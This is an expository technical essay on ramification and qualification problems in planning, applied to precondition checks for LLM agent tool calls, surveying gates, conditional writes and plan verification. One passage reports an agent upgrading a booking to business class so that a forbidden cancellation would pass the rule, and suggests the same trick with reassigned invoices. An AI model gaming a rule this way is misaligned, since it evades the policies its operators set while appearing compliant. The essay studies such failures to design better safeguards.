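```lisp
(:derived (safe ?i - invoice)
   (or (on-file ?i) (archived ?i)))
```

No action may change `safe` directly. The planner or checker recomputes it in every state. The 1998 version of PDDL had such rules, called axioms, and PDDL 2.2 reintroduced them in 2004.

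A derived predicate can refer to itself, which helps with long chains. If invoices refer to customers, line items refer to invoices and notes refer to line items, a cascade can run through all of them:

```lisp
(:derived (depends-on ?x ?y - record)
   (or (refers-to ?x ?y)
       (exists (?z - record)
          (and (refers-to ?x ?z) (depends-on ?z ?y)))))
```

One record depends on another if it refers to that record directly or refers to something that depends on that record. `delete_customer` can then remove every record that depends on the customer, however long the chain of references is.

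A deletion that spreads to other records is a lasting change, so it belongs in an effect or a causal law. Derived predicates suit facts that a system recomputes, like the list of customers with unpaid invoices. If the presence of an invoice were a derived fact, true when the invoice is stored and its customer is on file, the model would correctly predict the result of deleting Ada's record. But if a colleague later created a new record for Ada under the same number, the model would wrongly predict that her invoices reappear, because deleted rows don't come back when a customer is added again.

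*In Defense of PDDL Axioms* (Thiébaux, Hoffmann and Nebel, 2005) proves that derived predicates cannot, in general, be translated into ordinary actions and effects without more than polynomial growth in either the description or the plans. Adding actions that compute the derived facts step by step keeps the description small, but the plans may become exponentially longer. A checker should therefore evaluate derived predicates itself, which is fast for a fixed set of rules, instead of making tool authors spell out their consequences.

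### When only new things are affected

The same problem arose with web services well before language model agents. In the 2000s, researchers tried to combine services automatically using their declared preconditions and effects. The declarations used terms from an ontology, a shared vocabulary that also contains axioms, such as "every invoice is a financial document". These axioms act as domain constraints, usually called integrity constraints. Each call to a service can therefore have ramifications, and working them out is harder than ordinary reasoning with the ontology.

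In a 2009 paper on message-based service composition, Hoffmann, Bertoli, Helmert and Pistore described an easier case they called "forward effects", in which every ramification of a call involves at least one new object that the call has created. A tool called `create_invoice` could meet this condition. If there are three invoices and the tool creates a fourth, the axioms imply further facts about the new invoice but don't change what was true of the other three. The checker doesn't have to work out which old facts are no longer true, so ordinary reasoning with the ontology is enough. In a narrower version of this case, the researchers could translate the whole problem for an existing planner that handles uncertainty.

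Many agent calls are like this, such as opening a ticket, placing an order or drafting a document. `delete_customer` isn't, because all of its ramifications concern invoices that existed before the call. A company could therefore write causal laws first for the tools that delete or overwrite things. It can safely leave the tools that create things for later only if nothing reacts to a new object by changing an old one. If a new order automatically reduces the stock count, for example, the effects are no longer forward.

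### Can a language model work out the ramifications?

Causal laws might be less necessary if a model could foresee indirect effects by itself. *ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) tests how well language models reason about actions, using sequences of up to 19 actions in eight planning domains. The questions ask whether a fact is true after the sequence, what the whole state is, whether an action can be carried out and what effects it has. Models did worst on the harder types, averaging 33.16% on questions with numbers and 51.19% on questions that combine several skills. The benchmark also includes ramification constraints, so some answers depend on indirect effects.

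These scores are from 2024 and are a poor guide to current models, which reason much better. More importantly, a benchmark has to supply its constraints so that its questions have definite answers, whereas Ada's assistant sees a tool described as "Permanently deletes a customer record" and has no access to the `on delete` setting. A strong model may well suspect a cascade, since cascades are common, and ask before it acts, but it can't deduce which of three settings an administrator chose. If the constraint and the setting are written down, a short program can work out the effects in a few steps, and there is little reason to leave that to a model.

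### Who knows about the reactions

Thielscher remarks that no method can derive an indirect effect if the description contains no hint of it. The practical difficulty for Ada's company is that the relevant knowledge is spread across several people.

A software vendor may ship `delete_customer` to a thousand companies, each with its own database settings. One company may have added a trigger, a procedure that the database runs automatically after certain changes, to copy deleted customers to a marketing list. Another may use webhooks, which are messages that a service sends automatically to other systems when something happens, to close a deleted customer's account with a delivery company. The declaration that the vendor ships with the tool can't include any of this, and the agent didn't set it up.

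The causal approaches at least let a company record such knowledge. A causal law connects facts without mentioning a tool, so the company can keep its own file of laws next to the vendor's declarations. A program could fill in part of that file by reading the database's foreign keys and `on delete` settings. Cascades written into application code are harder to find, and triggers can contain arbitrary code. An administrator can usually list the webhooks, but whoever runs the receiving system decides what it does with a message.

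Mail rules are even harder to account for because they belong to individual people. Suppose the assistant emails the second invoice to a clerk whose inbox automatically forwards anything with the word "invoice" to an outside bookkeeper. The email tool's declaration correctly lists one new message in one inbox, but it doesn't include the forwarded copy, and only the clerk could have told the checker about the forwarding rule.

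## Can all the preconditions of an action be listed?

Nobody can list all the conditions that a call to `delete_customer` depends on, so asking everybody is not enough to find all its preconditions. The forwarding rule was different, because the clerk could have described it if somebody had asked.

McCarthy, in *Circumscription*, illustrates this qualification problem with a rowboat. To cross a river in one, a person needs unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. Adding more conditions soon makes the rule almost impossible to apply, and people can still think of others. McCarthy imagines giving a river-crossing puzzle to an "inventive dunce", who objects to the solution because the boat might leak. If McCarthy changes the puzzle to rule out leaks, the dunce suggests that a sea monster might swallow the boat.

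Another well-known example is a potato in a car's tailpipe, which stops the engine from starting. Drivers don't check for one, and Thielscher's *The Qualification Problem* explains why a program shouldn't have to either. If "no potato" were an ordinary precondition, the program would have to verify it before expecting the engine to start, and it would have to rule out every other obstacle too. A checker that stops at any unconfirmed precondition would have the same problem. If someone added twenty conditions to `delete_customer` and the checker couldn't observe three of them, it would reject every deletion.

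A database constraint set to `restrict` also adds a precondition, but an administrator can look that one up.

### Assuming that nothing is wrong

McCarthy's answer was to assume that an action works unless something prevents it, and that nothing prevents it except what the known facts imply. Circumscription makes this exact. Let A be the known facts and P a property, such as "prevents the deletion". Let A(Φ) be the same facts with another property Φ in place of P. Circumscribing P adds this assumption for every Φ:

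```
if    A(Φ) is true, and everything with property Φ has property P
then  everything with property P has property Φ
```

In other words, if a narrower property fits the facts, P is no wider than that property. Suppose the checker is given two facts: maintenance prevents deletions, and no maintenance is under way. Let Φ be a property that nothing has. Φ fits these facts, so nothing has P either, and the checker concludes that nothing prevents the deletion. If maintenance then begins, Φ no longer fits the facts, and the checker has to withdraw its conclusion. This can't happen in ordinary logic, where adding a premise never removes a conclusion.

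Lifschitz found a fault in this method in 1987. In Thielscher's version of the example, a robot can move a block or glue it to the table. Nothing seems to be wrong, so the robot should be able to do either, although it shouldn't be able to move the block after gluing it. This expected version of events has one abnormality, the stuck block. But other versions also have only one. The glue might be unusable for some unknown reason, so that the block never gets stuck, or the gripper might be broken from the start. Circumscription keeps all these versions and draws only the conclusions they share. Each action fails in at least one version, so the robot can't conclude that it can do either, even if it isn't planning to use the glue.

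The fault resembles the one in the Yale shooting problem, where a gun became unloaded for no reason. Thielscher's 2001 repair treats an abnormality as a fluent that actions can cause. The program assumes that there are no abnormalities at the start and that none arises later without a cause. Gluing the block causes it to be stuck, so that abnormality holds. Nothing has broken the gripper, so the program assumes that it works, which leaves only the expected version. The repair needs a solution to the ramification problem, because the abnormality is often an indirect effect. *A Circumscriptive Formalization of the Qualification Problem* (Kartha, 2001) also combKartha's solutions to the frame and qualification problems, using nested theories of abnormality.

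For Ada's assistant, the company could write a causal law that closing an archive folder prevents `archive_invoice` from working on it. The checker would then reject a plan that closed the folder first, but would otherwise assume that archiving works.

This gives the checker a presumption rather than a guarantee. McCarthy notes that the conclusion is correct only if the program has considered all the relevant facts. One may treat circumscription as a rule of inference in a puzzle, but in life it is "a rule of conjecture". A program can act on the conjecture at once or look for more facts first.

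McCarthy objected to using probabilities to handle unlikely obstacles, arguing that people settle on the normal interpretation before they have thought of sea monsters, let alone estimated how likely they are. Tenenberg, in *A Statistical Solution to the Qualification Problem*, avoids listing the obstacles by having the agent record how often each action succeeds when certain known preconditions hold. A company could easily collect such figures for its tools and use them to decide how many failures to plan for, but the figures would not predict which call will fail.

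### Conditions for success and conditions for safety

The presumption is reasonable for what might be called success preconditions, which an action needs in order to work as described. It is much riskier for safety preconditions, which must hold for the result to be acceptable. Here are three conditions that the author of `delete_customer` might leave out:

| Missing condition | What the tool does if it is false | Result |
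|---|---|---|
| No other program has locked Ada's record | Returns an error and changes nothing | Ada stays on file, and the assistant can try again |
| Nobody has merged Ada's record with Ben's | Deletes the merged record | Ben's data is lost too |
| The archive holds all of Ada's invoices | Works exactly as declared | Two invoices are lost |

The first two are success preconditions and correspond to what Thielscher calls strong and weak qualifications. A strong qualification makes the action impossible, as when a block is glued to the table. A weak one lets the action go ahead but changes its result, as when a slippery block falls out of the gripper and lands on the table. Leaving out a success precondition is harmless if the tool reports an error and changes nothing, but dangerous if the tool does something else instead.

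A clean failure can still cause harm if the agent doesn't notice it. Suppose the archive is full, so `archive_invoice(inv2)` returns an error. If the assistant has already sent all three calls of its plan, the deletion goes ahead and destroys the second invoice.

In the third row, the tool returns no error because it works correctly. Safety preconditions can't all be listed either. But when somebody has named one, the checker should require evidence that it holds, because a wrong assumption about the archive leads to the loss of two invoices, whereas a wrong assumption about a lock only makes one call fail.

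A company can add a safety precondition to a tool without changing the tool's code. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) defines a wrapper that takes the same input as the original tool and runs the same routine only if a given condition holds in the starting state. In one example, the routine releases money from escrow and the condition is that the agreed goal has been met.

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when such a condition is incomplete. They replayed 3,456 proposals from three small language models as writes to a database. The proposals were for infrastructure tasks, such as restarting a job or deleting a file. The complete condition allowed no unsafe writes in the situations it was designed for. Unsafe writes resulted from 8.0% of the decisions when the condition left out company policy, and from 6.4% when it left out the record's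 status, which is a success precondition. Leaving out the status was unsafe because a plain database write overwrites a job's status even when the job has the wrong one, rather than failing cleanly.

### Shakey and the closed door

Planning researchers had a practical way to cope with missing preconditions by 1971. Their robot at the Stanford Research Institute, later famous as Shakey, checked its progress as it carried out a plan. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, describes the program that did this, PLANEX1. For each point in an n-step plan, it works out what must be true for the rest of the plan to succeed. Fikes calls this set of facts a kernel:

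```
K(n+1) = the facts that the goal needs
K(i)   = Pre(action i)  ∪  (K(i+1) \ Add(action i))
```

Each kernel contains what the next action needs, plus whatever later steps need that this action won't supply. If the company's archiving rule counts as a requirement of the deletion, Ada's three-step plan has these kernels:

| Kernel | What must be true | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| K(4) | Ada is off file | none, the task is done |
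| K(3) | Ada is on file, and all her invoices are archived | `delete_customer(ada)` |
| K(2) | Ada and inv3 are on file, and all her other invoices are archived | `archive_invoice(inv3)` |
| K(1) | Ada, inv2 and inv3 are on file, and all her other invoices are archived | `archive_invoice(inv2)` |

Before every step, the program looks for the first true row, starting from the top, and takes the action in that row. If a colleague has already archived the second invoice, K(2) is true and the program skips the first call. If archiving the third invoice fails and changes nothing, K(2) is still true and the program repeats the call. If a fourth, unarchived invoice arrives, no row is true, so the program looks for a short plan that makes one of them true. Archiving the new invoice is enough.

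In one of Fikes's scenarios, a robot recovers from problems that nobody listed in advance. It has to push three boxes together, but its model has one box in the wrong place, omits another and shows a closed door as open. The robot bumps into the unknown box, adds it to the model and tries again. It finds that two of the boxes are already together, so it skips a push. At the closed door, it plans a new route through two other doors.

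If the cause of a failure persists, an agent could repeat the action forever. Thielscher later proposed that the robot should assume an accident and try again after one failure, but conclude after a second failure that something is wrong with the block. A software agent could follow the same rule for calls that are safe to repeat, such as Ada's deletion, which would only return an error if it had already gone through. Zheng and colleagues point out that a response can time out after the write has gone through, so repeating a refund might pay the customer twice.

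*Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) describes monitoring and replanning in SIPE, a later system that assumed new information would arrive as logical facts. This assumption is more reasonable for an agent that can query a database than for a robot with a camera. The agent still has to make the query, because a tool's success message is not evidence that the archive holds a readable copy.

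Monitoring handles missing success preconditions well as long as failures have no harmful side effects. It can't make up for a missing safety precondition when the action is irreversible. Shakey could back away from a box, but replanning can't recover an invoice once its only copy is gone.

### Between the check and the call

Thielscher also notes that even a driver who checks the tailpipe for a potato can't be sure that it stays clear during the walk to the driver's seat. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. For Ada's assistant, a fourth invoice might arrive after the check but before the deletion.

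Agents are especially exposed to changes between checking and acting because they take so long to decide. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which two agents worked on a live computing cluster. The first was repairing services that ran a faulty version of their software, while the second was making a trial copy of one of those services. The second agent read the service's version at 4.5 seconds and created the copy at 6.1 seconds, and the first repaired the original at 8.2 seconds. The first agent had listed the services to repair before the copy existed, so it didn't repair the copy. Both agents reported success, but the copy still ran the faulty version. If the agents had run one after the other, in either order, the copy would have been correct.

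Such gaps are common. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks that needed at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, an earlier call read something that had to stay unchanged for a later call to be correct.

The simplest remedy is to check again immediately before the call. When Lilienthal and Hong combined pairs of calls into single tools, the average gap between the two calls fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, because the model no longer ran between them. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, had browser agents check a web page for changes just before acting on it, which reduced the gap from seconds to around a hundred milliseconds. Some gap remained because a browser has no standard way to freeze a page while an outside program acts.

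Rechecking gives good protection against changes that come at a bad time by chance, but not against someone who can time a change to fall in the small gap between the recheck and the write. Zheng and colleagues ran their tasks on a PostgreSQL database while other programs changed the same records. When they forced each change into the gap, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same share as with no check. When the changes came at random times, at most 0.2% of rechecked writes were unsafe, compared with 66.0% of unchecked writes in one of the busiest settings.

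A conditional write closes the gap between the check and the change for the conditions it covers. The agent sends the condition along with the call, and the tool tests it and makes the change in one indivisible operation. The condition can be that nothing has changed since the agent last looked. In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), every file has a version number that goes up with each edit, and a write must include the version it expects. If that version is out of date, the tool rejects the write and returns the current text with a list of the changes. The condition can also state the facts that matter, such as "the job has failed and nobody has restarted it".

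Zheng and colleagues compared these approaches. They also tried five hazards that the stated conditions didn't cover:

| What the write requires | Harmless changes that blocked it | Unsafe writes under covered hazards | Uncovered hazards that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change anywhere in the system | 100% | 0% | 2 of 5 |
| No change to this record | 80% | 0% | 2 of 5 |
| The stated facts still hold | 0% | 0% | 5 of 5 |

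The last column shows the qualification problem again. Stating the facts avoids needless refusals but protects only against problems somebody anticipated. A version number catches some unanticipated changes, because the author doesn't have to predict which ones matter. For an irreversible deletion, that protection seems worth a few needless refusals.

The version number should come from the program that runs the agent, not from the model. In 43.7% of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a version other than the one it had seen. Sometimes the version it gave happened to match the record's new version, and 14.7% of the model's decisions led to unsafe writes. There were no unsafe writes when the program supplied the version it had recorded.

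A version number on Ada's record wouldn't catch the fourth invoice, because adding a row to the invoice table doesn't change her row in the customer table. The two hazards that got past every check were of this type. In one, the agent deleted a file just as another program added a reference to it. Zheng and colleagues first added a search for references to the delete command. This stopped the deletion if the reference was already saved, but failed in all 100 trials where the two operations overlapped, because the search used a snapshot from before the reference was saved. What worked was a lock that both programs had to take first. For Ada, assuming the invoice table records which invoices are archived, it might look like this:

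```sql
begin;
select id from customer where id = 'ada' for update;
delete from customer
 where id = 'ada'
   and not exists (select 1 from invoice
                    where customer_id = 'ada' and not archived);
commit;
```

The second line locks Ada's row, and the program that adds invoices has to lock the same row before it adds one. In the experiment, the locking raised the median time for a deletion from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. Locks add little delay when a program holds them only for the final check and the write. When Lyu and colleagues made agents hold locks for their whole task, the agents blocked one another so often that working in parallel was only 1.04 times as fast as taking turns.

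Some conditions are stored outside the database. If a manager's approval is in another system, the manager can withdraw it just after the assistant has checked it. Zheng and colleagues suggest tying the approval to the write, for example with a token that the tool validates when it makes the change.

A rejected write also needs a useful explanation. When Zheng and colleagues told the models only that the version had changed and gave them a possibly outdated copy of the record, the models tried the unsafe action again 48.2% of the time. This fell to 1.6% when the message included the failed condition and its current value. These were small models, and stronger ones would probably do better with the vague message, but a specific one takes almost no effort to provide.

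An agent can't make a write conditional unless the tool or database supports it. If the vendor's `delete_customer` accepts no condition and the company can't change the database, the assistant can only recheck and then call the tool immediately. An invoice that arrives in the fraction of a second between the two steps will be deleted with the others.

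## How many mistakes do precondition checks stop in today's agents?

Rechecking a condition just before a call helps only if the condition rules out mistakes agents really make. Several experiments from 2026 measured this. In the most direct one, researchers put simple checks in front of an airline's booking tools. The net gain in successful runs was about a sixth of the number of runs that had failed without the checks. Other checks caught most of the mistakes they were built to catch, but many of those mistakes would have caused an error message anyway.

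### An airline's booking tools

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves customers played by another language model. The agent receives the airline's policy as text, along with tools for reading and changing the reservation database. The tools don't enforce the policy. For example, `cancel_reservation` checks that the reservation exists and then cancels it, even if the fare rules forbid that. Similarly, `delete_customer` works whether or not the archive holds Ada's invoices.

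The benchmark scores a run by the final state of the database. With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, 78% of the observed failures were silent failures, in which an action reports success but leaves the database in the wrong state. Because no tool returned an error, neither the agent nor a person reading the transcript had a reason to try again.

Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates by hand from the policy. A gate is a small program that reads a proposed call and the current database, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. To find out how often the gates were right to block a call, the researchers compared each blocked call with the benchmark's correct solution. They counted a block as correct if that solution did not include the call.

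| Gate | What it blocks | Calls blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancellations that the rules on fare, timing, insurance or flown segments forbid | 161 | 161 |
| Read before write | Changes to a record the agent hasn't read in this session | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage | Updates that misprice free bags or remove bags against the policy | 42 | 2 |
| Passenger count | Any change to the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

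The agent tried each of the 50 tasks five times without gates and five times with them. It succeeded in 74 of 250 runs (29.6%) without gates and 105 of 250 (42.0%) with them. In a repetition with 15 new runs per task, success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. Gates also made the agent more consistent, raising the share of tasks it solved on all five attempts from 8% to 26%. The improvement came mainly from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something. On the other 24, the change was small enough to be due to chance.

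The gates also seemed to help GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, whose success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. Reddy and colleagues call this result suggestive because they did not repeat it and the plausible range for the gain starts just above zero. In 43 of 250 runs, the stronger model still attempted writes that the gates rejected. Both models are now old, and current ones may need the gates less often.

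Nearly all the benefit came from the cancellation gate. The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42, and removing it increased success in a test of five candidate gates. A badly written condition can therefore be worse than none, even if a program applies it perfectly.

The cancellation gate was most useful in a task where the customer lies to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gate solved this task in all 16 runs, while those without it solved it in at most 1 of 16. The gate takes its facts from the database, so the customer's lies don't affect its decision. But in another task, the agent kept getting the same rejection, never found a permitted plan, and failed all five runs.

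These gates fail open, meaning the call goes ahead if the gate crashes. That is reasonable in an experiment on task success, where a crashing gate would otherwise block good calls. For a deletion like Ada's, a gate that fails closed and refuses the call would be safer.

Reddy and colleagues also tried gates where they expected little benefit. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, the tools already enforce many of their own preconditions and return an error when a call breaks one. Adding gates there reduced successes from 40 to 37 out of 64 runs, largely because a bug in one gate blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. On BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, a gate that checked calls against the tools' schemas never blocked anything in 200 tasks. The gain also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On eight airline tasks picked for this kind of mistake, it was 30 percentage points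 instead of 12.

The researchers tested the gates on the same tasks they had used to develop them, and they didn't find out whether stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well.

People may not need to write the conditions by hand when the policy is clear. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a language model turned the same airline policy into 16 rules in a single call. The rules were right in 32 of 33 hand-written test cases. In 100 runs, a gate enforcing these rules let through no write that broke them. The rules would also have allowed all 49 writes in the benchmark's correct solutions.

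### Commands, files and packages

Some preconditions don't need to be written by anyone, because the computer can already check them. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested this with shell commands, the typed instructions many agents use to control a computer. The valid examples were 1,986 commands from a human-maintained collection of cheat sheets. Althoubi altered such commands to make 7,944 invalid ones, divided equally among four types of error: a nonexistent program, broken syntax, a wrong long option, and a wrong short option.

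The checker uses the shell to check the command's syntax without running it, looks for the program on the computer, and compares the options with those in the program's help text. Together, these three tests caught 95.8% of the invalid commands, but they also flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. Every false alarm occurred because the options test failed to find a real option in the help text. The syntax and program tests alone caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command only if it fails one of those two tests, and giving a warning for an unknown option.

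The figure of one half reflects how Althoubi built the collection. It had four groups of equal size, and the two exact tests caught every command in two of them. The proportions could be quite different in a real agent's work. Althoubi also checked 42 commands written by a Claude model, but all were valid, so they can't be used to estimate how many real mistakes the checker would catch.

The same study covers edits to program code, where failures are often silent. An agent might read a file, decide to replace lines 40 to 52, and send the edit after somebody has added a line at the top. When Althoubi shifted files by one line, edits by line number damaged 99.1% of the files without raising an error. Edits that quoted the text to be replaced never changed the wrong place, as long as the program required an exact match and refused ambiguous ones. If the quoted text was no longer there, the edit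 failed.

The quoted text works as a precondition sent with the call, much like the condition in a conditional database write. Strict checks also let fewer edits through. Althoubi's safest method for applying edits made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials, but on files that had changed, it applied only about half of the single edits, while a more permissive method applied 98%.

All these tests check whether the agent can carry out an action as written. Althoubi states that the checks cannot catch a valid command with a harmful effect. A command that deletes the folder with Ada's invoices would pass if its syntax were correct and the program and options existed.

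*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,398 recorded runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix software bugs. In 43.9% of the runs, the agent made at least one call that assumed something false about its environment, such as that a file existed or a package was installed. When agents recovered from such a mistake, they typically needed three more steps to do so.

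The StateMirror checker works out a call's preconditions from the call itself. For instance, a script containing the line `from dvc import DVC` needs a package named `dvc` that provides something named `DVC`. When an agent tries to run the script, StateMirror finds the package but no `DVC` in it, so it warns the agent before the script runs. If StateMirror can't determine whether a precondition holds, it lets the call through.

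Annotators labelled 2,508 calls from failed runs of four coding agents and found 1,401 faulty in this way. StateMirror caught 1,011 of these (72%) and raised 64 false alarms. It missed the other 390 mostly because it had failed to extract preconditions from the call. This is another case of the qualification problem, here in a setting where many of the conditions are unusually easy to check.

In a test with 100 faulty calls, agents that received a warning wrote a replacement without the flagged problem in 95 cases. Shan and colleagues then took 79 programming tasks in which StateMirror had found a faulty call, and ran each task from that point with and without blocking the call. Blocking reduced the time taken by 15.8% and the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) by 11.8%. The agents solved 48 of the tasks either way.

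That result makes sense because a call that needs a missing file generally fails with an error. The agent reads the error and tries something else, so the check only saves it a failed call. In the airline tasks, the forbidden call succeeded and the database stayed wrong. A precondition check therefore improves results most when the tool would otherwise carry out the bad call.

### Checking the plan and then each call

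According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), the checks so far examine one call at a time, which suits agents that decide what to do as they go. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines per-call checks with a check of the complete plan before the agent starts.

A language model drafts formal rules from the policy and the tool descriptions, then people correct the draft and add what is missing. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24 rules for the airline tasks, 33 for the retail tasks and 41 for Toolathlon. Toolathlon is a collection of longer tasks, and the researchers used only those on files, documents and terminals. Most rules concern the order and content of calls. For example, before cancelling a reservation, the agent must confirm that the passenger hasn't flown any part of it.

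The agent then writes its plan as a small program with branches, and the verifier Dafny checks that every call's precondition holds, that the plan never gets stuck, and that every path through it obeys the rules. One plan looks up a reservation, works out how long ago the customer booked, and cancels if it was less than a day ago. Dafny rejects it because no step checks whether any flight segments have already been flown. The agent has up to eight attempts to repair a plan. While the agent works, a monitor also checks each call against the same rules and blocks any that would break one.

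He and colleagues tested how much each part contributes on the 50 airline tasks. In this table, a success is a completed task in which the agent broke no rule:

| Setup | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without any check | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| With plan verification | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| With reusable sub-plans as well | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
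| With the monitor on each call as well | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verifying the plan made little difference by itself. Some plans still failed verification after the agent had used all its attempts, and the agent was free to depart from a plan that had passed. If Ada's assistant submits the safe three-step plan and then calls `delete_customer` first, the earlier check doesn't stop that call. He and colleagues also describe a strict mode in which the agent can make only the calls that the plan allows at that point. A company that relies on checking plans in advance needs a mode like this or a second check at each call.

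The zeros in the last row show only that the monitor works, because it enforces the same rules that the researchers used to count violations. The researchers also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results. The count would miss any harmful call that no rule covered.

Success rates are better evidence, and the system raised them on one set of tasks but lowered them on another. On the 114 retail tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90.4% with the full system and 53.5% without it, even counting runs that broke rules. Much of this difference came from guidance rather than blocking, because the unguided agent often collected all the information it needed and then handed the customer to a human instead of making the change. On 43 Toolathlon tasks, the same model completed 18.6% with the system and 30.2% without it, although fewer than half of the runs without it were free of violations.

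He et al. also repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer planning attempts. Their system averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, a simpler rule monitor, averaged 48.0%, but their ranges overlapped. Planning made each airline task about four times as expensive as running the agent alone.

In one airline run without any guard, a customer wanted to cancel two reservations, and the policy allows cancellation in business class. The agent upgraded one reservation to business class, which had the side effect of meeting this condition, and then cancelled it. He and colleagues consider this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit, but the benchmark gave the run full credit.

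The agent had made a precondition true by changing something else. A gate might not have stopped it either. The researchers' formula for this rule requires that a previous lookup found the reservation in business class, and a new lookup after the upgrade would have satisfied it. An agent could get around a rule about Ada's invoices in the same way, by reassigning them to another customer before deleting her. A precondition specifies what must be true but not how the agent may make it true, so enforcing one can encourage the agent to cause a new side effect.

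### Attaching the condition to the tool

*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) tested one precondition in two places. The agents worked for a simulated bank and had to verify a customer's identity before changing anything.

In one version, a program divided the conversation into phases and offered the agent only the tools for the current phase. The phase with the write tools was supposed to come only after verification. But the program had to infer the phase, and when it inferred the wrong one, the agent could skip verification. This version also lowered task success on four of five models.

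The researchers then attached the same condition to the write tools, so that a write could run only after a successful verification. Unauthorized writes fell to 0 of 467, and task success did not drop. The condition now depended on a recorded fact instead of a guess about the conversation. Likewise, the invoice check in Ada's assistant should be attached to `delete_customer`, not to a conversation stage called "account closure".

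*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives every tool a precondition and a postcondition, in the style of Tony Hoare's 1969 logic for reasoning about programs. It keeps a store of trusted facts. The agent can call a tool only if the tool's precondition holds in that store, and a result enters the store only if it satisfies the postcondition.

With GPT-5.2, this approach solved 45.5% of a set of repository management tasks, compared with 39.4% for the best alternative. It also did better than the alternatives in most other comparisons. Liu and colleagues report how many tasks the agents solved and how often a judging model preferred their solutions. These figures don't measure how many bad calls the contracts prevented, or whether the calls that went through changed anything they shouldn't have.

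Checking a postcondition is also too late for an irreversible action. If the result of `delete_customer` fails the check, the system can keep a false statement out of its store, but the action has already deleted the invoices.

### Could a second language model do the check?

A second model could check actions against the policy as written, so nobody would have to write formal conditions. It might also flag dangers that no rule mentions. Experiments so far have tested this approach mostly on conditions that a program can check, and it did poorly.

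*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents planning tasks in ordinary language and used a hidden PDDL model to check whether each action's preconditions held. An action with a false precondition ended the run, which happened in 67% of runs on solvable tasks. When a critic, which was a separate call to the same language model, reviewed every action first, the share was 66%. The critic rejected many proposals, but each rejection used up part of the agent's limited number of calls, and the share of runs that reached this limit rose from 0.6% to 15.0%.

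The critic read the same history as the agent and couldn't query the state itself. The agents looked up the current state before only 7.3% of their actions. If neither model has checked whether the archive holds Ada's invoices, the critic's opinion adds little. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the smaller versions of both, which are far behind current models. Stronger models would probably keep better track of the state, but they still couldn't know facts missing from the history.

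Shan and colleagues compared StateMirror with three newer models. Each model received a summary of the files and recent edits, and judged whether a call would fail because of a false assumption. The best of them overall, Qwen3.7 Plus, caught 53% of the faulty calls and raised 330 false alarms, while StateMirror caught 72% and raised 64. Qwen3.7 Plus took a median of 17.7 seconds per call, and StateMirror took 1.5 milliseconds. A model that could search the files itself would presumably have done better, but much of the checking would then come from the search.

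Wrong reasoning can also be the problem. In Nguyen's *VerAct* experiments, performance fell by 41% when models verified their own actions. Most of the errors came from confusion about time, and most of the rest were arithmetic mistakes. With a symbolic checker instead, agents succeeded in 80.1% of cases and broke none of the stated constraints in 28,080 runs. Ordinary code can easily compare dates and add up amounts, so there is little reason to give these jobs to a model.

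Other conditions depend on what people have said, which code can't check as easily. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a system in which code checks the facts in the tools' state and a separate decision model answers fixed questions about the conversation. Across eleven agents, the system improved results fairly consistently on telecom tasks and function calling, but less reliably on the airline tasks. In Ada's case, code would check the archive, and a model might judge whether she had asked for her record to be deleted.

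None of these four experiments used the second model to look for side effects that no rule covered, such as a likely cascade. The model may be more useful for that.

### Permitted calls with unwanted effects

The experiments differ in where the conditions come from and what counts as a mistake:

| Experiment | Source of the conditions | What the check tests | What counts as a mistake in the results |
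|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | Researchers, from a written policy | Whether the policy permits the write | A wrong final database |
| Althoubi | The shell, installed programs, help texts and quoted code | Whether the action can run as written | An invalid command that passes, or an edit in the wrong place |
| Shan and colleagues | A program, from the call itself | Whether files, packages and names exist | A faulty call that passes |
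| He and colleagues | A model's draft, corrected by researchers | Whether the plan and each call follow the rules | An incomplete task or a broken rule |
| Lim and colleagues | Researchers, from the bank's procedure | Whether the agent has verified the customer | An unauthorized write or a failed task |
| Liu and colleagues | Contracts for each tool | Whether the call and its result meet the contract | A task left unsolved |

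These checks test whether a call is permitted, well formed or possible. None of them predicts everything the call will change and compares those changes with what the user asked for. Ada's one-call plan would pass them all unless somebody had written a condition about her invoices. The call has the right form, her record exists, and the assistant may well have verified her identity.

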